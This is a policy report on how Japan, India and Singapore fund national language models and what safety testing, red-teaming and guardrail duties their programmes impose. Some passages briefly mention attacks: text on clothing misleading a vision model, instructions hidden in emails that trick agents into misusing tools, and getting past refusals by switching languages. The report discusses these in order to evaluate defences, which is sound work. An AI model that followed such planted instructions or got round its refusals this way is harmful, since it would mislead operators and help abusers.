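Asilla is a Japanese company whose software watches security-camera footage for unusual events. In 2026 NEDO selected its plan for two vision-language models, which can describe images or video in text. According to NEDO, both start from Qwen3.5. The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, will run on a local server and analyse events as they happen. The larger, with 27 billion, will run in the cloud and help build a database describing recorded footage. Asilla has collected 8 million video records of abnormal events. It plans to write captions and about 1.5 million question-and-answer pairs for them, and to continue the models' pre-training in two stages. It will then offer the result to shopping centres and office buildings, where security companies struggle to find guards.

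The published rules ask the following of Asilla:

- Its use of the footage and of Qwen3.5 must not infringe anyone's intellectual property.
- It has to pursue an ambitious numerical target and show how it can reach it.
- It pays a third or half of the eligible costs itself, depending on its size, and all of the others.
- It has to share its development know-how as far as it can, along with the problems that the trials solved and the effects they had.
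- It has to protect its core technologies, report on this when NEDO asks and correct any shortcomings.
- It has to follow the grant rules and NEDO's administrative manual.
- If METI kept the clause on external models for 2026, Asilla must answer official questions about Qwen3.5 and follow instructions on how to use it.

Refusals matter less in a security camera system than in a chatbot, since guards are unlikely to ask it for dangerous instructions. The model is more likely to cause harm by misjudging a person. It might report somebody as a threat because a disability makes them walk unsteadily, or raise more false alarms about teenagers than about adults. Such models can usually read text in images, so an intruder might also try to mislead one with a message written on a T-shirt.

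Asilla will compare its models with existing ones on how well they recognise and understand abnormal events and how accurate they are at the trial sites. Accuracy at the sites should include false alarms, a safety problem that Asilla also has commercial reasons to reduce. The published rules don't require Asilla to report separate figures for different groups of people, so a good average could hide a high error rate for one of them. The rules also don't require a comparison with the original Qwen3.5 to check whether the extra training removed any safeguards. Privacy law or a customer's contract may require more than NEDO does. The six-month project was due to begin in July 2026 at the earliest, so any results will probably appear in 2027.

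Some other 2026 grantees do plan safety work, because of their industry or because they sell safety technology. Direava is developing a model that predicts what will happen next in a surgical operation, and intends to assess the model's safety and reliability in line with the rules for medical AI. Elith is building a guardrail for banks and other financial firms. This is a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs and answers, and it is meant to catch attempts to manipulate the chatbot, leaks of customers' data and breaches of financial regulations. Elith will train it on labelled examples of unsafe text and publish the benchmark it uses. GENIAC therefore does pay for safety technology when an applicant proposes it as a product, but the guides do not require other grantees to install Elith's guardrail or run its benchmark.

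### The GENIAC-PRIZE for safety research

METI and NEDO have also offered prizes for safety research through the GENIAC-PRIZE, which they announced on 9 May 2025. NEDO (2026) puts the total purse at 800 million yen. METI and NEDO's *GENIACｰPRIZE（NEDO懸賞金活用型プログラム）の概要* lists three themes: AI agents for industry, tools for government examiners such as patent officers, and ways to find and reduce the risks of generative AI. The safety theme accounts for a little over a quarter of the money. Its top three prizes are 70, 50 and 30 million yen, and the best entrants in an optional preliminary round receive at least 5 million each.

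Entrants to the safety theme must identify a risk and develop a technology that reduces it. NEDO takes its examples of risks from the government's AI Guidelines for Business. Entrants demonstrate a prototype in the preliminary round, and in the final round they must supply a product that the judges can operate themselves or direct the entrant to operate. They must also evaluate the product, justify their choice of evaluation method, and explain which weaknesses remain and which new risks the product might create. One of the eight judges is a researcher at Japan's AI Safety Institute.

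With small changes, these rules could serve as a safety section in the call for models. An applicant would explain what could go wrong with its model, how serious that would be, what it would do about it and how it would measure success. But the two competitions are separate. Any company, university or other legal entity in Japan can enter the prize, whether or not it has received computing support, and the guides for the model calls don't require a grantee to enter or to adopt a winning technology. Stockmark, which received support in 2025 for models that read complex business documents, also chose to enter the prize's safety theme, with a tool that masks confidential information and checks a chatbot's answers against the web.

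The prize rules also treat foreign models differently from theme to theme. Entrants to the industrial theme have to build and test an agent that uses a Japanese model, even if they submit one based on a foreign model. In the theme for government examiners, a Japanese model earns extra points, and METI and NEDO refer entrants to an official warning about using DeepSeek and similar services at work. In the safety theme, the organisers have no preference about where the model comes from. This suggests they prefer Japanese models mainly for industrial reasons and, in government offices, because of worries about data.

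The Government of Japan has published summaries of the entries, including results that the entrants measured themselves. NTT Docomo Business entered a guardrail for Japanese text, which it says handles the language's ambiguous expressions better than existing products. On several data sets, the guardrail scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on a measure that combines missed risks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Trend Micro, a security company, worked on detecting instructions hidden in emails or web pages that trick an AI agent into misusing its tools. It reports that it detected 99.3% of such attacks in a standard test.

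Shisa.AI's entry is the most relevant to models with a foreign base. The company wanted to remove biases that a state or organisation has built into a model and that lead it to refuse certain questions. On questions chosen to provoke such refusals, it reduced the refusal rate from 32.2% to 2.8%, while the model's score on a general Japanese test rose from 4.93 to 5.48. This training could also make the model less likely to refuse requests that it ought to refuse, but Shisa.AI's published summary gives no figure for that.

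## India: selection criteria, milestones and separate safety projects

IndiaAI, the agency under India's Ministry of Electronics and IT (MeitY) that runs the national programme, asks applicants about ethics, which NEDO's scoring tables do not cover. Its call for proposals has a criterion on fairness, data protection and "ethical AI guidelines" but does not mention safety testing or red-teaming. The government funds safety research through separate projects, and no published rule requires the funded teams to use the results. The Indian Navy wants much more from the developer of its own model, even though that developer will get its computing time from the same programme.

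### What the call asks for

The official summary of the call is MeitY's press release *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), issued on 30 January 2025, the day the call opened. Janmabhumi, a Malayalam-language newspaper, reproduced the call's detailed English text, including the evaluation criteria and what a proposal must contain. The call mentions ethics in four places.

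| Place in the call | What it asks for | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Models with "robust mechanisms for bias mitigation, fairness, and ethical AI principles" | An aim, which binds a team only if its funding agreement repeats it |
| Criterion on ethics | Commitment to fairness, inclusivity and bias mitigation; adherence to guidelines on data protection, security and ethical AI; compliance with the law | Scored criterion |
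| Criterion on scalability | Industry benchmarks and best practices for accuracy, fairness and robustness | Scored criterion |
| Contents of a proposal | A section on measures for fairness, transparency and privacy, and on ethical AI guidelines | Close to an eligibility rule, though a few sentences might satisfy it |

Ethics is one of seven selection criteria, alongside the team, its approach, its timeline, the planned uses, scalability and finances. The call gives no weights and sets no minimum mark. MeitY's press release is firmer, stating that ethical compliance "will require" obeying two laws and having strategies against bias. If the reviewers followed that wording, they would have rejected an applicant with no plan for bias, however good the rest of its proposal. But IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*, a notice inviting applicants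 to an online briefing, leaves ethics out of its list of criteria. IndiaAI was probably abbreviating, but an applicant who relied on the notice would have had little reason to spend time on ethics.

The two laws are the Digital Personal Data Protection Act and the Information Technology Act. Developers must obey them with or without public money, so naming them in the call adds little, though it might let IndiaAI stop paying a team that breaks them. Compliance with privacy law also shows little about how a model answers dangerous requests.

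The call does not specify which "ethical AI guidelines" apply. They cannot be the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the government released on 5 November 2025, six months after the call closed. Applicants could presumably choose whichever guidelines suited them.

The call mentions bias more often than any other harm, and bias matters in a country with so many languages and social groups. A farming assistant might, for example, give women worse advice than men. A team that took the criterion seriously would need to measure such differences, which would count as safety testing. But it could earn a good mark for this work without checking whether its model helps with fraud or violence. The call lists "robustness" under model performance, so the term could refer to handling spelling mistakes rather than resisting manipulation.

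The call covers documentation in even less detail. Applicants must describe measures for transparency, but the call does not define transparency or require a model card.

### Whether a team may start from a foreign model

The call requires teams to train on diverse Indian data sets but has no rule on base models. Teams that are not yet registered as companies must register within 30 days of selection.

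Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who headed IndiaAI, spoke at an online session for applicants shortly before the first deadline of 15 February 2025. He said a team could build on an existing open-source model if it convinced the experts reviewing proposals, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. Outlook Business' *AI Models Seeking Govt Funding Must Address Sector Specific Problems* reports that, when asked about foreign companies, he said applicants could form a consortium but would have to merge into a single entity that belongs to India.

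India leaves reviewers to decide whether a model built on a foreign base qualifies, whereas METI drew a line between continued pre-training and fine-tuning. Reviewers will probably learn which base a team plans to use, because proposals must describe the model's architecture and training method, and shortlisted applicants give a detailed presentation. They could then ask what tests the foreign developer ran in Hindi and how the team will check that further training hasn't weakened the model's refusals. The published criteria don't call for these questions, and reviewers may care more about whether the model is Indian enough to fund.

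### Compute credits, grants and the state's licence

IndiaAI first supports a team with a grant, credits for computing time, or both, and releases them as the team reaches milestones. It may later invest more in exchange for shares, on mutually agreed terms. Under the terms MeitY announced in January 2025, the mission pays up to 40% of the cost of computing time for eligible users, at prices the government has negotiated with cloud companies.

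The computing time for a safety test is cheap. MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists a lowest bid of 1,224 rupees an hour for a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A team that used one for a full day to test its model would pay about 29,000 rupees, or less than 18,000 after the largest subsidy. Paying people to write test questions in Tamil or Bengali and judge the answers would probably cost far more. An Indian applicant can ask for that money because the call lists personnel among the costs in a proposal's budget, whereas large Japanese firms have no obvious way to claim testers' wages from NEDO.

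Each applicant proposes its own milestones, with a timeline and deliverables, and reviewers judge whether they are clear and realistic. Selected applicants then sign a formal funding or investment agreement. The call, MeitY's press releases and IndiaAI's notice to applicants contain no safety milestones. A team might have proposed one, such as a red-teaming report before release, or IndiaAI might have required one when it negotiated the agreement, but the public documents describe the payment method without giving any team's actual milestones.

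The developer owns the model, but the government gets a perpetual licence to use it for public purposes. Singh told applicants that they could make money from their models while the government kept "full autonomy" to use them for the public good. MeitY expects Sarvam AI, the first company it selected, to support public services through a project called "2047: Citizen Connect". The state is therefore likely to deploy models it funds, which gives it a direct interest in knowing how they fail.

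A perpetual licence could also outlast the developer's interest in the model. If a state office still using a funded model five years after release found that it gave dangerous medical advice, the licence alone would not oblige the developer to repair it. The call's request for a plan to maintain, evaluate and improve the model comes closest to a duty after release, but reviewers only rate the plan, and its stated purpose is to keep up with new needs, data and technology. If IndiaAI became a shareholder, it might have more influence at that stage, depending on the size and terms of its stake.

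### Twenty supported models

IndiaAI received 506 proposals by the time the call closed on 30 April 2025. It reviewed them in monthly batches, in the order they arrived, so reviewers had to decide whether a proposal was good enough before seeing all its competitors. MeitY chose Sarvam on 26 April and announced Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI on 30 May. Aryan reported in *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs* that the government picked eight more in September, including Fractal Analytics and BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay.

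By July 2026 the number of models selected for support had reached 20. Business Standard's *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission* reports the minister's written answer to the lower house of parliament, which listed 12 large language models and 8 small ones. An August answer, reported in Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission*, gives the same total but calls the 12 "Large Multimodal Models", which can also handle images or sound. If all 20 came from the original 506 proposals, about one in 25 was selected.

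The government had also approved 9.3 million GPU hours of subsidised computing time for 237 projects. Most of these projects cannot be among the 20 selected models, so their teams presumably never had to answer the call's questions on ethics. A rule attached to the computing time would apply to far more developers than one in the call for models.

Funding varies enormously among the selected teams. Express Computer's *12 Made-in-India foundation models powering the India AI mission* lists support of 1,058.5 crore rupees for BharatGen, which plans models of up to a trillion parameters, and 1.06 crore for Tech Mahindra, which is building a model for Hindi dialects. A red-teaming exercise that BharatGen could easily afford might use up much of Tech Mahindra's grant.

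Plans have also changed since selection. MeitY announced that Sarvam and Soket would each build a model with 120 billion parameters. Sarvam's largest release has 105 billion, and Soket's EKA-1 has 26 billion, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Larger models may follow, and a smaller model can be the better choice. But if a model's size can change this much after selection, the safety work promised in a proposal could shrink too, unless the agreement requires it.

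EKA-1 came out in early November 2026 with two small models from ZenteiQ, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) quotes Soket's chief executive describing EKA-1 as tailored to banking, financial services and cybersecurity. The model writes code and carries out multi-step tasks, so an obvious safety test would be whether it helps an intruder as readily as it helps a bank's security team.

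Officials also promote these models for "air-gapped" computers, which are cut off from outside networks. Air-gapping protects the user's data, but it also stops the developer from seeing how people misuse the model or sending out a quick fix. A fault missed before release could therefore go uncorrected for a long time. IANS mentions no safety results, but its report is short and based on an official statement, so it could easily have left them out.

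The same is true of IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), which covers a launch on 26 November. Chariot Artificial Intelligence trained a language model and a speech generator from scratch. The company is presumably Gan AI under a new name, because IANS counts it among the first four teams selected and Gan AI's project was also about generating speech.

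Chariot's shared alphabet represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts with 350 letters. The company reports that this encodes Indian text in up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokeniser, and that the model performs 5 to 8% better in Indian languages for the same computing time. The shared alphabet might also help a model that has learned to refuse a request in Hindi refuse it in Telugu, where safety examples are probably scarcer. This is worth testing, because a way of getting round the refusal in Hindi could equally start to work in Telugu.

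The speech generator works in English and ten Indian languages. Its most obvious danger is impersonation, such as a phone call that seems to come from a relative who needs money. Testing it with a list of harmful written requests would reveal little about that risk.

States can also fund safety technology as a product. Genloop, another selected company, is building Kavach, a 2-billion-parameter model that moderates content in all 22 scheduled languages listed in India's constitution. The call does not require the other teams to use Kavach. GENIAC similarly funds Elith's guardrail.

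### Sarvam before and after selection

Sarvam has published a model built on a foreign base model as well as models it trained from scratch. The state seems to have funded only the models trained from scratch.

According to its model card, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* is based on Mistral Small 3.1, a French model with 24 billion parameters. Sarvam fine-tuned it and reports an average improvement of 20% over the base on Indian-language benchmarks. The company started from the version that Mistral had only pre-trained, which left most of the refusal training to Sarvam.

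The mission probably did not pay for Sarvam-M. NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025) dates the model's release to 23 May 2025, less than four weeks after the government selected Sarvam to build a different and much larger model. MeitY mentions Sarvam-M among the company's earlier launches and does not claim to have funded it. Sarvam may still have used some subsidised computing time, since companies could apply for that separately.

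The government does help distribute the model through AIKosh, the official repository of Indian data sets and models. The entry for Sarvam-M (AIKosh, 2025) has a tag that identifies its Mistral base, but many of the other information fields read "N.A." A ministry would have to check the tags to learn where the model came from. IndiaAI could add a field for safety tests to this form without changing any grants.

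Sarvam trained its later models from random weights, using the mission's computing time. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company did all the training in India, using data it had curated itself for pre-training, fine-tuning and a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers. Sarvam AI's documentation page *Sarvam-105B* puts the larger model's pre-training text at 12 trillion tokens, not far below Meta's total for Llama 3.1.

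The model card, also titled *Sarvam-105B*, has sections on architecture, benchmarks and how to run the model, but none headed safety. The listed benchmarks normally measure ability, and they cover knowledge, coding, reasoning, mathematics and "agentic" tasks, in which a model acts through other software. Sarvam may have tested for harmful behaviour and described the results elsewhere, in which case a link on the card would help people who download the model.

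Users of Sarvam-M can look up the known faults of the earlier model it was built on. Sarvam 105B has no such base model, so the developer's own tests matter more. Funders therefore have a good reason to ask for tests of domestic models as well as those built on foreign ones.

Sarvam has withdrawn Sarvam-M from its online service and recommends the newer model. Because Sarvam had already published the weights under Apache 2.0, people who have a copy can keep using them.

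### Thirteen projects on responsible AI

The mission funds safety research through the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of its programme. MeitY announced the first eight projects, along with plans for an IndiaAI Safety Institute, on the day it opened the call for models. MeitY added five more in October 2025, chosen from over 400 proposals, according to Sakshi Post's *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country*. Together, these are the 13 projects that the minister reported to parliament in July 2026.

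Several of them could be useful to the teams that build models. PIB, the government's press office, describes a project at IIT Jodhpur on "machine unlearning" in open-source models in an annex on the first eight. The project aims to remove selected knowledge from a trained model while harming its other abilities as little as possible. A team that adapted a foreign model might use such a method to remove, say, detailed instructions for making a toxin. The developer would still need to test whether the knowledge was gone, because a model can fail a direct question and still answer a reworded one.

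Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, is working with the government's Telecommunication Engineering Center on Track-LLM, a framework for testing language models. The researchers want to find gaps in how existing frameworks cover particular uses of a model. This matters for a general model that might be used in schools, banks and warships.

IIIT Delhi and the same engineering centre are developing a certification process for fairness. An assessor would first judge how much risk of bias a system carries, then choose suitable measures and run the tests. This could give funders a way to check the call's vague commitment to "bias mitigation". CivicDataLab's ParakhAI is meant to involve citizens in auditing systems that make decisions about them, and they might find faults that engineers in Bengaluru would not think of.

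The 2025 projects include tools for penetration testing of language models, which simulates attacks to find weaknesses and may overlap with red-teaming. Another project measures gender bias in language models for agriculture, one of the sectors the call's models are meant to serve. Other projects aim to detect deepfakes, including fake voices in real time, so the mission funds both speech generators and ways to detect their misuse.

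Other projects are less closely related to national language models. For example, NIT Raipur is trying to reduce bias in medical image analysis and diagnosis, and IIT Mandi is working with a state forensic service to detect forged signatures and doctored video.

None of the published documents requires a model grantee to use any of these tools. The call for models does not mention the safety projects, and MeitY's press release describes the two programmes under separate headings. The parliamentary answers of July and August 2026 do not link them either. An individual funding agreement could include such a requirement, but there would have been few tools to require at first, since the first projects were just beginning when the call opened.

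That excuse is weaker for teams selected later and for milestones still to come. IndiaAI funds both the models and the safety research, so it could ask the penetration testers to try their tools on EKA-1 before Soket receives its next instalment. This would give the researchers a realistic model to work on and Soket a test by people with no stake in the launch. Unfinished tools could produce misleading results, however, so IndiaAI would do better to require the test first and set a pass mark later.

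### What the Indian Navy asks for

iDEX, a defence ministry innovation scheme, sets out the Navy's requirements in a challenge for companies titled *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model*. The winner is to build a model that handles text, images, audio and sensor readings, in English and major Indian languages. The Navy wants small versions for office computers, a large one for missions, and specialised ones for uses such as coordinating swarms of autonomous craft.

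The work the Navy is buying explicitly includes guardrails, evaluation and red-teaming, so a company that delivered the model without them would not have finished the job. In an IndiaAI proposal, by contrast, applicants may offer red-teaming as an extra in the hope that reviewers will value it.

The Navy also asks for reproducible builds and auditable supply-chain control. A build is reproducible if a second team can repeat it from the same source material and get the same result, which makes it much harder to hide a change. Reproducibility is harder to achieve for a large model than for ordinary software, because chips working in parallel can round numbers slightly differently from one training run to the next. Auditable supply-chain control means an inspector can trace each component to its source. For a language model, these components should include the training data, the software libraries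 and any existing weights.

These demands mainly concern security, but they would help with safety too. If testers find that a model gives a strange answer when a prompt contains a certain phrase, good records could help them find out whether the cause is the data, the fine-tuning or a downloaded component. Neither MeitY nor IndiaAI asks for such records in the published criteria for civilian models.

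Ownership also differs. The Navy is to own all source code, training data and weights exclusively, and the developer must train naval staff to update the model themselves. This solves the maintenance problem that IndiaAI's perpetual licence leaves open, if the Navy can keep enough skilled people. Exclusive ownership also makes it hard to build on a foreign model. The challenge does not explicitly forbid this, but a company could not make Mistral's or Alibaba's published weights the Navy's exclusive property, and the Navy calls for a "fully sovereign" model.

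The winner will train its model on IndiaAI's subsidised GPUs, which the Navy promises to help it access. The same GPUs may therefore be used by one developer that must red-team its model and another that has no published duty to do so. The Navy has stronger reasons to be strict, since a wrong answer on a ship at sea could lead to deaths, and as the customer it can demand more. But the published challenge does not specify the number of tests, the harms to test for or a pass mark, so the amount of red-teaming will depend on the Navy's contract with the winner.

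## Singapore and its neighbours: when a public body builds or sponsors the model

AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme, itself trains the country's best-known national language model, SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). The National Research Foundation (NRF), a government body, pays for it. As with Japan's LLM-jp-4, there is no outside grantee to bind, so safety duties would have to come from the NRF's terms with AI Singapore, AI Singapore's internal rules on when a model is ready, or its usual practice in publishing test results and warnings.

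AI Singapore's managers could quickly adopt an internal rule requiring a red-teaming report before any model is released, but they could drop it just as quickly, and outsiders might never hear of it. NEDO has to publish its criteria because applicants need them, whereas AI Singapore has no applicants, so its model cards and test results are the best public evidence of what it does. Withholding money is also a weaker threat, because a government that stops paying its own developers mostly damages its own programme.

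### A S$70 million programme

The money comes through the National Multimodal LLM Programme, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes on its official page of the same name as a two-year initiative with S$70 million from the National Research Foundation. IMDA, AI Singapore and the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) launched the programme in 2023. It uses the National Supercomputing Centre's machines (A*STAR, 2023).

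The programme supports two families of models. SEA-LION handles text and, in some versions, images. A*STAR's MERaLiON transcribes and translates speech, and is also meant to recognise a speaker's emotion, gender and intent. Organisations including DBS Bank and an office of the health ministry are exploring uses for MERaLiON. Its safety tests would have to cover speech, since a bank or clinic might treat a caller worse if the model misclassified an unfamiliar accent as anger.

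IMDA wants the programme to train researchers, help companies build products and create a "trusted environment" for AI. It links the last aim to research on how language models work and on AI governance. This is the closest thing to a safety duty on the page, and IMDA names no test that either model must pass before release.

In February 2026 a member of parliament asked which indicators the government used to judge the programme, and the answer from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information also left out safety. The ministry said that scientists and engineers had learned to build and fine-tune models, and that organisations such as Indonesia's GoTo and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, had developed applications with them. It also listed collaborations with Google Research and Microsoft (MDDI, 2026). These indicators measure skill and uptake, although a user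 such as a central bank would also want to know how a model fails. The answer was short, and officials may track more than they told parliament.

The original two years should have ended around the end of 2025, but AI Singapore still credited NRF's funding initiative in September 2026. The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* reports on a plan for more public funding through 2030. If some of that money goes to SEA-LION, NRF will have an obvious opportunity to add a release test to its terms.

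### Five foreign suppliers

Leslie Teo, who heads SEA-LION, told United Daily News (2026) that his team began by building a model from scratch and now mainly fine-tunes open models such as Gemma and Qwen. He values the early experience because it means the team could, in the worst case, build its own model again, so suppliers can't charge Singapore whatever they like.

AI Singapore's model cards list the base model for each version of SEA-LION. For example, *Llama-SEA-LION-v3.5-70B-R-NVFP4* is built on Llama, *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B* on Gemma, and both *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL* and *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* on Qwen. *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* is built on Apertus, a Swiss model.

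| SEA-LION version | Starting model | Licence on the card |
|---|---|---|
| v3.5, 70B | Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| v4, 27B | Gemma 3 27B IT (Google) | Gemma Terms of Use |
| v4, 8B, text and images | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (Alibaba) | MIT |
| v4, 8B | Apertus-8B-Instruct (Switzerland) | Apache 2.0 |
| v4.5, 27B | Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | MIT |

The fifth supplier is NVIDIA. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's technical report from September, describes two models built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, with 30 and 120 billion parameters. Continued pre-training of the larger model took less than eight days on 32 chips. At that speed AI Singapore can change base models several times a year, and it would have to repeat its safety tests each time.

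The model cards document the models' origins well. Unlike most summaries of Japan's 2026 projects, they name the base model, and they also give the licence and the funder. For v4.5, AI Singapore also names the much larger Qwen model whose answers SEA-LION was trained to imitate, and it promises to keep the card as a permanent record of the released version. IMDA's page does not require any of this. AI Singapore seems to do it by custom, and says it wants to return the benefits it has had from open-source software.

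### "Not been aligned for safety"

AI Singapore warns on the Llama, Gemma and Qwen model cards that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells developers and users to do their own safety fine-tuning. On the v4.5 card, last updated in May 2026, it adds that it did not test the model's robustness against adversarial prompting, which is the core of red-teaming. It also rejects liability for any damage.

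IMDA, by contrast, lists safety among SEA-LION's core capabilities on its programme page, last updated in January 2026, and describes the models as "Safety-tuned for SEA context".

The two descriptions may conflict less than they seem to. Most versions in the table start from a finished assistant and probably keep some of its refusals, so AI Singapore could truthfully warn that it added no safety training of its own while IMDA describes how the resulting model behaves. The word "aligned" is also ambiguous. The *SEA-LION* paper on version 3 lists "alignment" as a training stage, probably in the broader sense of teaching a model to give answers people prefer. Alternatively, a lawyer may have written a single warning for every card.

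None of this accounts for the missing adversarial tests. A ministry choosing a model should rely on its model card, because the team that trained the model wrote the card about one particular version.

Like AI Singapore, Meta leaves much of the safety work to developers, but AI Singapore spends public money and other public bodies use its models. If the central bank, a hospital and a school each have to do their own safety tuning, Singapore pays three times for work that largely overlaps. A bank does need different refusals from a school, and a model that refuses too much is a poor starting point for a team that studies hate speech. That is a reason to leave the last stage of tuning to users, but not a reason for AI Singapore to avoid running a common set of hostile prompts and publishing the results.

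AI Singapore offers a separate safety filter, SEA-Guard. *SEA-Guard* (2026) presents models in three sizes, from 4 to 12 billion parameters, that check prompts and answers for unsafe content. The developers generated about 870,000 training examples for each Southeast Asian language. Mark Pereira, AI Singapore's head of partnerships, recommends SEA-Guard as an additional layer of safety (Thian, *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*). Deployers are free to leave it out, and some will have a practical reason to do so because memory is limited. AI Singapore designed its latest models to run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, and a 12-billion-parameter filter would compete with the main model for memory, although the smallest filter would be easier to fit.

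### A safety test without a pass mark

AI Singapore measures its models with its own test suite, SEA-HELM. The safety part of the original *SEA-HELM* had a single task, toxicity detection, which covered four of the five languages but not Tamil. The model had to label hate speech in Indonesian and Vietnamese, abusive tweets in Thai, and tweets about Philippine elections. The researchers warned that a high score was "necessary but not sufficient" for safety in real use, but they set no passing score.

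The suite now includes a larger test, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses, all approved by native speakers, and covers local norms and taboos. Its developers found that existing filter models do well on English safety tests but consistently worse on Southeast Asian languages and contexts.

The new task still tests whether a model can recognise unsafe text. A model could label a request for a poison recipe as harmful yet supply the recipe when asked. Recognition probably helps a model refuse, but only testing the model's own answers would show whether it refuses.

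AI Singapore published the following safety scores for the larger v4.8 model and for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. A score of 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8, 120B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.00 | 10.20 | +10.20 |
| Filipino | 45.18 | 41.89 | −3.29 |
| Indonesian | 55.19 | 49.32 | −5.87 |
| Malay | 21.35 | 34.73 | +13.38 |
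| Tamil | 0.00 | 65.55 | +65.55 |
| Thai | 30.40 | 32.28 | +1.88 |
| Vietnamese | 47.42 | 47.50 | +0.08 |

The jump in Tamil is very large, but some of it may have little to do with safety. SEA-HELM requires each answer to follow a fixed format and gives no credit if the required tag is missing. NVIDIA's model was bad at following instructions in Tamil, scoring about 40 against 77 for SEA-LION, so it may have recognised some of the harmful prompts and still scored zero.

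The fall in the Indonesian safety score is more worrying. Indonesian was among the languages AI Singapore weighted most heavily in continued pre-training, so a shortage of text can't easily explain the fall. The model's overall Indonesian score rose from 70.78 to 73.10. The smaller v4.8 model also scored lower on safety in Indonesian than NVIDIA's comparable Nemotron 3 Nano, at 46.07 against 54.40, and lost almost 11 points in Thai. Filipino differs because AI Singapore included no Filipino text in continued pre-training and added some only during fine-tuning.

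Pereira points out to Thian that people get round a model's English safety training by asking in another language, and argues that SEA-LION's fluency in the region's languages makes it more resistant to this. The Tamil and Malay scores fit that argument, but the Indonesian scores don't, because the model got better at Indonesian and worse at spotting harm in it. The scores can't show whether he is right, since they measure fluency and recognition of harm, not resistance to hostile users.

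AI Singapore released v4.8 anyway. In its technical report, it acknowledges that safety is among the abilities with "language-dependent trade-offs", but it states no minimum score for release and describes no red-teaming. As far as AI Singapore's publications show, SEA-HELM is used to measure models and is not a condition of release. An unpublished release policy could still contain a threshold that v4.8 met.

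A simple rule would require a model to score at least as high on safety in every language as its base model. The large v4.8 model would have failed in Filipino and Indonesian. Blocking its release would have denied Tamil and Burmese speakers a much better model, so it might be wiser to release it with a prominent warning about the two languages. AI Singapore already has the data it needs to apply either rule.

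A user who looks only at the overall ranking would miss a fall in safety, because safety is just one of eight categories in the v4.8 report. If the categories count equally, as they did in the original design, a six-point fall in safety lowers a language's overall score by less than one point.

Nobody outside AI Singapore checks the result either. AI Singapore builds the model, maintains the tests and publishes the ranking, and three of the five people who created SEA-SafeguardBench also contributed to v4.8. AI Singapore does deserve credit for publishing scores on which its own model did worse. Singapore has an AI Safety Institute and two state-backed testing tools, AI Verify and Project Moonshot, but AI Singapore does not mention using them in the v4.5 card or the v4.8 report.

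The ranking may have more influence abroad. Teo argues in United Daily News that once such a ranking exists, the developers of Gemini, Claude and Qwen will start to improve their models for the region. If he's right, the new safety task could improve the base models before AI Singapore downloads them. He offers this more as a prediction than a finding, and a developer could raise its score by training on similar questions without making its model harder to misuse.

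### Indonesia and Thailand

Sahabat-AI, Indonesia's best-known language model, is led by two companies, GoTo and the telecoms operator Indosat. It is a private project, but Singapore's public money helped pay for the model it is built on. Any official endorsement it has doesn't give a ministry the power to demand test results, whereas a grant agreement could.

GoTo has since released another model. Yeo (2026), in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*, describes a 27-billion-parameter model for Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak. The company trained it on about 65 billion tokens for five days on 64 chips, then fine-tuned it for three days. GoTo says the model scored best overall across the five languages among the models it compared. The tests Yeo reports measure language performance, but a short news article could easily have omitted others.

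Government agencies, universities and media organisations helped GoTo gather text for this model. An agency that supplies data but no money could still ask for something in return, such as a report on how the model answers harmful requests in Javanese. Yeo mentions no such condition.

Thian reports that SEA-LION has helped migrant workers in Thailand understand cross-border law and resolve legal disputes. A worker who follows confident but wrong advice could lose a job or a residence permit. SEA-HELM's safety task would not detect such advice, because neither the question nor the tone of the answer is unsafe. A Thai lawyer would have to check a sample of real conversations to find it.

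AI Singapore also lists WangchanLION v3, a Thai relative of SEA-LION, among its published collections. Pereira says his team works with companies and governments to create "offspring models" for languages with little digital text. These partnerships give AI Singapore more influence than a free download does, because it could require a safety test before its engineers help. Pereira doesn't say whether it has done so.

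Singapore's documents can't show what sponsors require of ThaiLLM and OpenThaiGPT, which are separate Thai projects, or of the Malaysian, Vietnamese and Philippine projects. Each project's grant agreement or procurement contract determines whether the project has a safety duty and how much public money it receives. A minister's speech at a launch isn't good evidence of either, because a minister can praise a model that a company paid for entirely.

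### From Gemma to Sahabat-AI

AI Singapore used NRF money to build *Gemma-SEA-LION-v3-9B-IT*, a version of SEA-LION based on Google's Gemma 2. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* lists Sahabat-AI as a model that others are building on SEA-LION. The same page reports that 38 million monthly users of GoPay, GoTo's payment app, have access to an assistant called Dira. A fault in a widely used base model could therefore reach many people who have never heard of SEA-LION.

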